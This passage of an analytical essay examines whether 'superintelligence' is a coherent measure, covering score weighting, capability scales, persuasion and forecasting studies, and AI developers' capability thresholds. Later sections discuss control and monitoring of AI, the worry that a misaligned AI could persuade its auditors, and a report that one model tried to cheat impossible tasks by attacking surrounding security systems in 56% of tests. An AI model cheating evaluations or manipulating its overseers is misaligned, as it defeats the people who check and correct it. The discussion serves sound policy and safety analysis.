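He also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that "smarter than humans" means nothing. We can only deny that such a machine will exist if we understand what it would be, and a machine that outperformed us at everything we do would be smarter than humans in a clear sense. The prediction may be right, but it is a forecast about technology and needs its own evidence.

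Kelly's evidence is an analogy with physical machines. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut better than any person, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. He explains this with the engineering rule that designers cannot optimise every dimension at once, and concludes that a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. The rule applies to designs with the same resources, so a machine with far more resources can still beat a human on several dimensions, as a car is both faster than a sprinter and stronger than a weightlifter. Software also differs from physical machinery because a company can put a hundred specialised models behind one screen and sell them as a single assistant. The definitions of superintelligence don't settle whether such an assistant counts as one entity or many.

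*We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends ordinary talk of intelligence against these objections by treating concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Saying that Mike Tyson is stronger than the author's grandmother means, for example, that he would beat her both with free weights and on a weight machine, and it doesn't require an essence of strength. The comparison works because he would win every test. It would work less well between a weightlifter and a rock climber, since the lifter might win with a barbell and the climber hanging from a ledge. The defence therefore succeeds for large, consistent gaps in intelligence, but calling a system more intelligent when it wins some tests and loses others needs further justification.

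### Superiority without weights

Suppose we score two invented AI systems in three domains, with 100 as the score of the best living specialist in each. The first system scores 180 in mathematics, 120 in persuasive writing and 30 in running long projects. The second scores 130, 110 and 120. Three analysts combine the scores with different weights.

| Weights (mathematics / writing / projects) | Uneven system | Even system | Best specialists |
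|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 110 | 120 | 100 |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 138 | 124 | 100 |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 78 | 120 | 100 |

The uneven system fits what Chilson and Schwitzgebel say. Two analysts rank it above the specialists and the third ranks it below them. The analyst who cares most about mathematics ranks it above the even system. None of the three sets of weights is obviously right.

The even system beats the specialists whichever weights we choose, because its lowest score is 110 and a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score in it. Any other sensible rule for combining scores, including the rule in Model X that penalizes serious incompetence, will also put a system ahead if it is ahead in every domain. Model Y will give the same ranking, though it may give a different number.

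Nor do we need a common unit for mathematics and writing. If someone stretched the mathematics scale so that 130 became 1,000, the averages would change, but the even system would still be ahead in all three domains. Superiority in every domain only requires an order within each domain. (The word "greatly" in Bostrom's definition asks for more, since someone must decide how large a lead is large.)

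The objection doesn't show that "superintelligence" is meaningless, because a system superior to humans in every domain people care about would rank above humans on every version of the scale, even if no version is the true one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can reply that such a system will probably never exist, but that reply repeats their forecast.

This defence has a limit because each domain is a collection of tasks. The even system's 110 for writing might be an average of excellent speeches and poor condolence letters. If so, the system would no longer lead in every domain once we split writing into those two. A system that led in every task on the list would lead in every domain however we grouped the tasks, but that is a very strict requirement. Relaxing it to "virtually all" brings back the need to judge how much the exceptions matter.

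The defence also does little to support the way people talk about current systems, which all have mixed profiles. "GPT-5 is closer to superintelligence than GPT-4" compares two mixed profiles with a third, which generally requires weighting the domains. If the newer model is better in every domain, we can say it has moved in the right direction, but not how far it has to go. A model that outperforms the best specialists in five of six domains may be a year from outperforming them in the sixth, or it may be stuck, and we can't tell which from the number of domains where it is already ahead.

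### Measuring how fast a system learns

One response is to measure how quickly a system can learn to do something new, instead of listing what it can already do. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, propose this as a new goal for the field in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026).

Goldfeder and colleagues start from the claim that humans are not general, and that we feel general because we can't see our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They ask that a definition of the field's goal be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject the popular definitions of AGI because each fails at least one of these criteria. They say that matching a well-educated adult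 wouldn't make a system truly general, and that no system with finite resources could perform well in every computable environment.

Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly an agent acquires new skills. They prefer this to a checklist because the number of possible skills is unlimited, so nobody could test them all.

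The definition of SAI mostly avoids a single scale. It requires a system to be able to learn to outperform humans at any human task, so the tasks don't have to be weighted against each other. A model that knew no chemistry but could surpass every chemist after a day's training might already meet this part of the definition, but it would not meet Bostrom's until the training was over. The difference is useful because, for someone worried about what a model could soon do, its potential may matter more than its current abilities.

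Combining learning times across tasks into a single measure of speed requires arbitrary weights, just as combining performance scores does. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in one hour and crystallography in ten, and another learns bookkeeping in ten hours and crystallography in one. With equal weights, they tie at 11 hours. If bookkeeping counts double, the first system ranks as faster, with a total of 12 hours against 21, and if crystallography counts double, the second ranks as faster by the same margin.

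Goldfeder and colleagues come close to admitting this. They include a task outside the human domain only if it has "utility", which excludes an endless number of pointless tasks, but they have not yet defined utility or said how to decide which tasks are important. They mention economic value and societal agreement as options and say the choice is largely separate from their arguments. No one can calculate an overall speed without making that choice, though it may not affect their case for specialisation. They would also have to define speed, because two systems can rank differently depending on whether it is measured in hours of training, number of examples or energy used, especially if one system has ten times the hardware.

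They also question whether one system could be best at everything. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which they summarise as the result that no single general-purpose learning algorithm works best for every problem. They add that a system with limited resources does better if it devotes them to fewer tasks, and conclude that we should use different AIs to predict protein structures and to fold laundry.

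This is a good reason to expect specialists to beat generalists of the same size, but a weaker reason to doubt superintelligence, which only has to beat humans. The theorem covers all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, and human tasks are a tiny and unusually orderly part of that set. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a combined system might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different kinds of question to different parts of itself. Some models already work this way. Bostrom's definition does not require every part of a superintelligence to be good at the same things.

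### Counting the domains a system covers

If a single score is going to come back anyway, its author can at least state the choices behind it. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, attempts this. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. Chojecki scores AI systems from 0 to 1 on ten axes, such as autonomy, planning, memory and economic throughput. One of the axes is generality, which starts from a simple count:

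$$\widehat{G} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\{\bar{q}(F_i) \ge \tau_i\}$$

- $F_1, \dots, F_N$ are families of tasks, which together make up the whole test. Each family must contain at least five tasks.
- $\bar{q}(F_i)$ is the system's average quality on the tasks in family $F_i$, from 0 to 1.
- $\tau_i$ is the quality that counts as good enough in that family.
- $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the system reaches that quality and 0 if it doesn't.
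- $\widehat{G}$ is the share of families that the system covers. A final step rescales it between a chosen baseline and a chosen target.

A system that covers three families out of four gets 0.75 before rescaling, and better performance in those three will not raise it. The score therefore depends on breadth, as a measure of generality should. By default, each family counts equally, however many tasks it contains.

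That default gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the families. For example, a test might have twenty tasks, five each in mathematics, programming, office work and long projects. A system scores 0.9 on every mathematics and programming task and 0.5 on all the others. A score of 0.65 is good enough in any family. Half of the mathematics and programming tasks come from a hospital, as do half of the office work and long-project tasks, and the rest come from a bank.

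| How the tester groups the twenty tasks | Average quality | Families covered | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming, office work, long projects | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Technical work, office work, long projects | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics, programming, practical work | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Hospital tasks, bank tasks | 0.7, 0.7 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |

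The system did the same work in all four rows, and every grouping has at least the required five tasks per family, but its generality score ranges from one third to 1. In the last row, the strong technical results hide the weak practical ones. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.75 would drop that row's score from 1 to 0 without changing the others.

A tester can limit this problem by publishing the families in advance and never changing them. Chojecki also asks for each family's results alongside the total, which would expose the trick in the last row. With a fixed list, a rise from 0.5 to 0.67 means that the system now covers more of that list, not that it covers two thirds of everything a mind can do.

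Chojecki combines the ten axes into one index with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and so penalizes unevenness. With two axes of equal weight, a system that scores 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.3, while a system that scores 0.4 on both gets 0.4. An ordinary average would put the uneven system ahead, by 0.5 to 0.4. Chojecki intends this penalty, and someone choosing a system to delegate work to might well agree with him, but a mathematician who wants the most powerful assistant for one hard problem would not.

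A zero on any axis also makes the whole index zero, however small that axis's weight. Embodiment, the ability to act reliably through a robot, normally has a weight of one half. For agents that are only software, Chojecki sets that weight to zero and shifts it to planning, memory and tool use. If he kept the weight on embodiment and scored such an agent zero for it, the agent's index would be zero even if it outdid every living scientist.

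Chojecki's levels are more robust than his index. To qualify as "full AGI", a system must reach a separate minimum on each required axis, including 0.90 for planning and 0.70 for coordination, and pass tests of whether it can maintain and improve itself. A surplus on one axis can't make up for a shortfall on another, so this check needs no weights between axes. It still depends on which axes he includes and where he sets each minimum. He too describes superintelligence, which lies above these levels, as being better than humans at any task.

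### Generality and capability as two numbers

A more modest fix is to report a system's breadth separately from its performance. Chojecki describes earlier "Levels of AGI" frameworks that do this using a grid, with breadth on one axis and performance relative to humans on the other. A calculator ranks very high on performance but very low on breadth. A competent person with many ordinary skills has far more breadth but performs at a lower level, and a superintelligence would have to be near the top on both.

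For each of the two invented systems, we could calculate the share of the three domains in which it at least matches the best specialist, then average its scores in those domains. The uneven system gets 67% and 150, and the even system gets 100% and 120. The three weighted averages hid the fact that the uneven system matches or beats the best specialist in fewer domains but has a higher average score in them. Neither system is ahead on both numbers, so we have no reason to call either one more intelligent.

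Using two numbers still requires judgement. The first depends on how we divide the domains, as we saw with the twenty tasks, and the second is still a weighted average. We could replace the average with the lowest score in any covered domain, which needs no weights. The uneven system would then have a depth of 120 and the even one 110, but the uneven system's score would no longer reflect how remarkable its mathematics is.

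The pair also doesn't show which domains a system lacks. If two systems each cover five of six domains at the same average level, they get identical numbers, even if one can't write poetry and the other can't find security flaws in software. Those numbers wouldn't help a government decide which system to worry about.

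## The objection that power matters more than intelligence

Some critics think that even a perfect measure of intelligence would measure the wrong thing, because the power to change the world comes from control over resources, tools and institutions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society.

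### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, Narayanan and Kapoor say, we are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the worry about superintelligence as a fear that AI systems will become more capable, gain power as a result, and then escape human control. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. They say that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about this, and so put their hopes in alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend even when the systems are powerful.

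Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. DeepMind's definition of ASI compares AI with human experts who have only the technology of 2010, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor let the experts use the AI itself. By their standard, AI could surpass unaided people at everything without surpassing people who use it.

They acknowledge that chess is an exception, since a player working with a strong program can hardly improve on its moves. They attribute this to the machine's speed, which they think matters little in most real work. But chess shows a problem with the comparison, because a person and a program together can match the program alone even if the person contributes nothing. That person is in control only if they can recognise and refuse a bad move.

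### Why adoption could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, the decision by a person or firm to adopt a product, and the product's spread through society. A method can improve suddenly, but they expect its economic effects to take decades because the later stages are slow.

Electricity's productivity gains did not show up in statistics until nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

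Safety concerns also slow adoption. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in testing. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but an early warning is only useful before then. In real use, the tool missed two thirds of cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are too old to show how much people rely on AI in late 2026, but they do show that counting users can greatly exaggerate how much AI is used. The history of electricity is better evidence, but only if adopting AI takes as much reorganisation as adopting electric motors did.

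### The predictions about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will greatly surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think that chance causes most of the error in many other tasks, and that humans already do these nearly as well as possible.

Suppose a candidate has a true 70% chance of winning an election. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and score 0.21 on average. Someone who said 60% would average 0.22, so even a perfect machine could improve on that person by only 0.01.

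In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at two such tasks, "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)" and "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They let the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools, and admit that they haven't decided how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as limited patience.

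### Persuasion in 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI persuasion so far, with four experiments covering 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

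| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still changed opinions about 50% more than they did. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an increase that could be due to chance, and was still 4.1 points below the AI's.

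The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

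In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7.

This does not quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is still untested as they worded it. Participants lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy and very little by giving away part of £1. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier test in which people could forfeit a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily and their generosity is weak evidence of whether AI could talk them into something dangerous. The human persuaders here also had no automated help during the conversations, since the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text.

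But their reasons for it look weaker. If expert humans were close to the limit of persuasion, AI could not have beaten them by so much. The result with the slowed-down AI shows that speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered irrelevant in most areas, can decide a contest in persuasion. But it also suggests that the AI understood people no better than the debaters did. A debater with an AI to draft replies might have done just as well, which is the comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

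The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. Gaining lasting influence this way would probably require reaching people repeatedly, which depends on access to their phones and social media feeds as well as on skill.

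### Forecasting in 2026

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September, an AI system won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

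The Cup covers much more than geopolitics. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* lists questions on the price of Brent crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak and restrictions on building data centres. An AI might have done well overall without being especially good at elections or wars.

Both sides of the contest also combine humans and machines. Start-ups built the leading AI entries, and their developers give them specialised data and test them on past events. Top human forecasters already use AI for research, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of these start-ups. Despite this stake in AI's success, the author compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI is the equal of human forecasters.

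Better evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026, the institute found that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. This result is compatible with the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, and it is what one would expect if both were close to the limit set by chance. But AI caught up quickly. A year earlier, *Tetlock Among the Machines* said that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. If AI now pulls well ahead on geopolitical questions, the prediction will have failed, and if it stays level for several years, Narayanan and Kapoor will look right about the limit.

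Conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chances of another, are more useful for choosing a policy. Experts who discussed them for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still worse at making them than top superforecasters were.

### Erdil and Besiroglu on growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded a company that aims to automate all work, accept that change could be rapid but reject the emphasis on intelligence. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Besiroglu said talk of an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became much more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities changed at the same time, and growth depended on all of them.

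Erdil doesn't think a shortage of good reasoning is what holds the world economy back. Better reasoning would help only alongside new supply chains, equipment and demand for new products. He illustrated this dependence with rough figures for labour and capital. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and a 1% increase in capital raises it by about 0.3%. If those rates held at any scale, doubling the workforce alone would raise output by 52%, doubling capital alone by 23%, and doubling both by 87%.

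Widespread AI could increase both. Besiroglu noted that an H100, a chip used for AI, cost about $30,000 and did about as many calculations per second as a human brain does by some estimates. With software as good as the brain's, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within a year. The proceeds could buy more chips, so he concluded that the economy might double in about a year. His calculation assumes that wages don't fall and chips don't become scarce as companies add millions of artificial workers. He and Erdil expect annual economic growth of 30% or more once AI can flexibly replace human workers. In 2025, however, Erdil did not expect AI to do everything a remote worker does until about 2045.

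This is almost the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change. The two pairs disagree partly about what businesses would have to do to use such systems. Erdil pointed out that companies already know how to take on new staff, who may need only six months to become productive even in a difficult job. If an AI could take over a whole job, the employer wouldn't have to redesign the workplace the way factory owners had to for electric motors.

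When Patel asked about superintelligence, Besiroglu said that the concept was coherent and that he expected such systems to exist, but that he didn't find the concept useful for thinking about the transition to advanced AI. Growth could accelerate drastically without any system that is better than humans at everything, and a system that was better at everything might have no effect if it were too slow or too expensive. DeepMind's definition excludes slow systems but sets no limit on cost.

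Erdil added that a Go program's rating rises as researchers improve it, and that the human level has no special significance. That is true for the people who build the program, but professional Go players have good reason to care when it surpasses them.

Patel also asked whether a million people like the mathematician John von Neumann would do more for growth than a million ordinary people, and Erdil agreed that they would do much more. So he too thinks the ability of individual workers matters, though other things can limit its effect. Whether growth is the right measure also depends on the question. An economist forecasting national income doesn't need the term "superintelligence", but a system able to seize control of a government might be dangerous long before it visibly affected growth.

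### Whether ability can obtain power

Defenders of the term can answer that ability is one of the main ways to get power. A sufficiently capable system could earn money, win allies, find weaknesses in computer networks and invent tools nobody else has. If so, a word for extreme ability also identifies the systems that could become extremely powerful.

The history of technology supports this answer better than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their comparison of modern humans with our ancestors shows that people with nearly the same brains can have much more power with better tools, but not that any brain could use those tools. A chimpanzee in a modern city has the same tools around it as we do and gains almost no power from them.

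Erdil told Patel that the gap between humans and other animals comes instead from language and culture, which let each generation learn efficiently from what others have found out. Other animals have to learn mostly from their own experience. He thought a person who grew up without language or culture would not do much better than a lion in unfamiliar surroundings. Patel suggested this implies that today's AI models may not have another leap of that kind ahead of them, since they already learn from the written record of human culture. But he disagreed with that implication, because AI systems will be able to copy and merge everything they know, which humans can't do.

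Forecasting is a small example of ability turning into resources. In the invented election, a contract that paid $1 if the favourite won might sell for 60 cents when it was worth 70. A trader who knew this would make 17% on average, even though the difference in forecasting scores was only 0.01. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for such contracts. This was among the best returns in Kalshi's history, so luck may explain a good deal of it. The money went to the account's owner, and the AI gained no power of its own.

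Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI's power limited by giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs that stop it if something goes wrong. They expect businesses to accept these limits because poorly controlled AI will make too many costly mistakes. But as AI makes fewer mistakes, companies gain less from paying people to check its work, so their incentive to accept the limits weakens.

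Narayanan and Kapoor also say that control is easier if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that an AI with harmful aims could persuade the people who are supposed to audit it. Their experiments don't show that it could, because they tested volunteers with no strong reason to resist, and a trained auditor who knows the risk is harder to persuade. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly leaves out military AI, where power is most directly at stake and where a government might accept weaker controls for fear of falling behind a rival.

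### The exchange with the authors of "AI 2027"

The best-known opposition to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* comes from the AI Futures Project. Its forecast "AI 2027", published the same month as the essay, describes AI systems that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can manage its risks through control without alignment, and that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". Members of the two groups also debated one another in pairs. In a guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that two contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them.

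At a workshop in July 2025, the two sides then looked for a strong disagreement about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed to find one. That November, they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agree that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, and that very rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

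The statement relies on a threshold term, "strong AGI", which means systems that can learn, adapt, act independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade, its effects will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. They consider superintelligence incoherent, but they used a similar concept to say what would prove them wrong. Requiring deployment also covers part of what they mean by power, since a system that nobody uses has little effect on the world.

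The two sides disagree about how anyone could build such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor call strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment, so a laboratory could not produce it just by making a language model larger. Developing it would require feedback from real-world use, which takes time. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", think that automating AI research could speed up the whole process. At the time of the statement, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

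They also disagree about what would happen afterwards. "AI 2027" accepts that restrictions and monitoring work on weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which is why it considers alignment so important. Kapoor and Narayanan think that other kinds of control will continue to help, though they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems recursively improve themselves.

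## The proposal to name specific capabilities instead

Several writers propose basing decisions about AI on particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or designing viruses, whether or not a system counts as AGI or superintelligence. Their reason is that people who disagree about intelligence and power can still prepare for dangerous AI if they can name the dangerous abilities. AI companies already make some decisions this way by setting capability thresholds, which are stated levels of a dangerous ability at which the company has to act.

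### One ability can be enough

A model that can break into the computers running a power grid is dangerous even if it can't manage a project that lasts for months. By Bostrom's definition, it isn't a superintelligence until it greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains. If its abilities are very uneven, the dangerous ones may pass the human level years before the weakest do, and anyone who waits for it to become a superintelligence will act too late.

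In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) makes a similar point about judging AI by what it does worst. By the time the worst abilities of a very uneven system match ours, its average and best abilities will be far beyond ours. Coey therefore calls this seemingly cautious measure "a lagging indicator, closer to the opposite of caution". Worst-case performance is still the right measure when one failure could be a catastrophe. Best-case performance matters more when one success is enough, as in proving a theorem or breaking into a network.

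Most serious attacks take several steps, however, and an AI might be good at only some of them. Coey uses a toy model for this, in which the result is the product of how well each step goes:

$$\text{output} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \max\{q_i^{H},\, q_i^{AI}\}$$

Here $q_i^{H}$ and $q_i^{AI}$ measure how well a human and an AI do step $i$, and the better of the two does that step. Coey intends the model for businesses, but we can apply it to a hypothetical attack with five steps, all of which must succeed.

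| Who carries out the attack | Chance of success at each of steps 1 to 4 | Chance at step 5 | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 50% | 80% | 5% |
| An AI alone | 99% | 20% | 19% |
| Whichever is better at each step | 99% | 80% | 77% |

The AI's weakness at step 5 offers little protection because a person can do that step. But if the AI were excellent only at step 1, the person and the AI together would succeed about 10% of the time, twice as often as the person alone but still rarely. An ability is most dangerous when it covers most of the steps at which people now fail.

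The argument shows that an AI can be dangerous without being good at everything, but not which abilities to worry about, so someone still has to choose them. Chess programs and AlphaFold are each far better than people at one thing, but neither threatens power grids.

### Three capabilities to watch

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang name three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. They fear that the first two would help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that the third could lead to recursive improvement too fast for people to control.

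In an FAQ at the end of the paper, they reject AGI as a measure. AI's abilities are so uneven that they expect no clear point at which anyone could say AGI had arrived. A system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it couldn't fold clothes or drive a car. They want policy to depend on progress in the three areas instead. Yet they keep the term "superintelligence" for systems vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks, and call other goalposts much vaguer.

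Superintelligence isn't much better defined than AGI, even in this paper. The abstract describes it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", but the answer about AGI leaves out the word "cognitive", so folding clothes counts only under the second wording. People would argue about whether an AI that was brilliant at most tasks but hopeless at a few was superintelligent, just as they now argue about whether current models are AGI.

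The different treatment makes more sense given how the paper uses the word. Hendrycks and colleagues think countries will deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They use "superintelligence" for what those countries would fear, an AI that could speed up every kind of military research at once, and a rough idea is enough for that purpose. They also expect superintelligence to come from AI systems that improve AI, which helps explain why automated AI research is on the list.

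But a government deciding when to sabotage a rival's data centre couldn't wait until the rival had a superintelligence, because by then it might be too late. It would need an earlier sign, such as automated AI research. "Superintelligence" can describe the danger, but it is no better than "AGI" as a signal to act.

### Toner's milestones

Toner also gives up "AGI" but keeps "superintelligence", in her case because it is still far enough from current systems for a vague word to be useful. For anyone predicting a sudden change, she suggests naming the milestone that would cause it:

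- Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as humans could lead to massive, permanent job losses, presumably because it could also learn whatever new work people moved into.
- Self-sufficient AI would no longer need humans for energy, chips or anything else, so it could dispense with us.
- AI that is conscious, or deserves moral consideration for some other reason, should change how we treat it.

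Only the first of these resembles an item on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Self-sufficient AI would need a very wide range of abilities, including mining, manufacturing and repairs, though it could be worse than humans at many of them. Adaptability is also a general ability, and consciousness isn't an ability, since a feeble system might be conscious. So Toner is proposing to replace a vague word with a specific cause and effect, even when the cause is broad.

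Toner also cites Ajeya Cotra, who complains that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over and mean different things to different people. Toner suggests that people who expect radical change should describe vivid results, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Forecasters could easily agree on whether that had happened, but it would be useless as a safety threshold because the AI responsible would already have been running for some time.

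### How OpenAI sets a threshold

Several developers have published policies that tie particular capabilities to safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Common elements include testing models in a way that doesn't underestimate their capabilities, and halting development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

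Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks an ability if it could plausibly cause severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be impossible without frontier AI and either immediate or irreversible. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. In April 2025, three areas met these criteria, each with two thresholds. They were nearly the same three that Hendrycks and colleagues had named the month before.

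| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
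| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because a model with such abilities could do harm from inside the company. When OpenAI published the framework, it had not yet specified safeguards for Critical models and said it would halt further development until it had done so.

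### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical cyber level

This rule became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirms that Astra had reached that level and describes the tests.

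Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

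Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on a computer if the user just opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

These results strongly support the claim that Astra is dangerous, but they don't quite match the definition. It requires a model to do this in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes only a few. OpenAI had to judge whether success on those few was enough, and it took the cautious view.

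The threshold led OpenAI to restrict Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and add monitors that can stop the model mid-task. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to do what its developer forbids. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In other tests, OpenAI gave both models extremely hard or impossible tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of these tests, while Astra did so in none.

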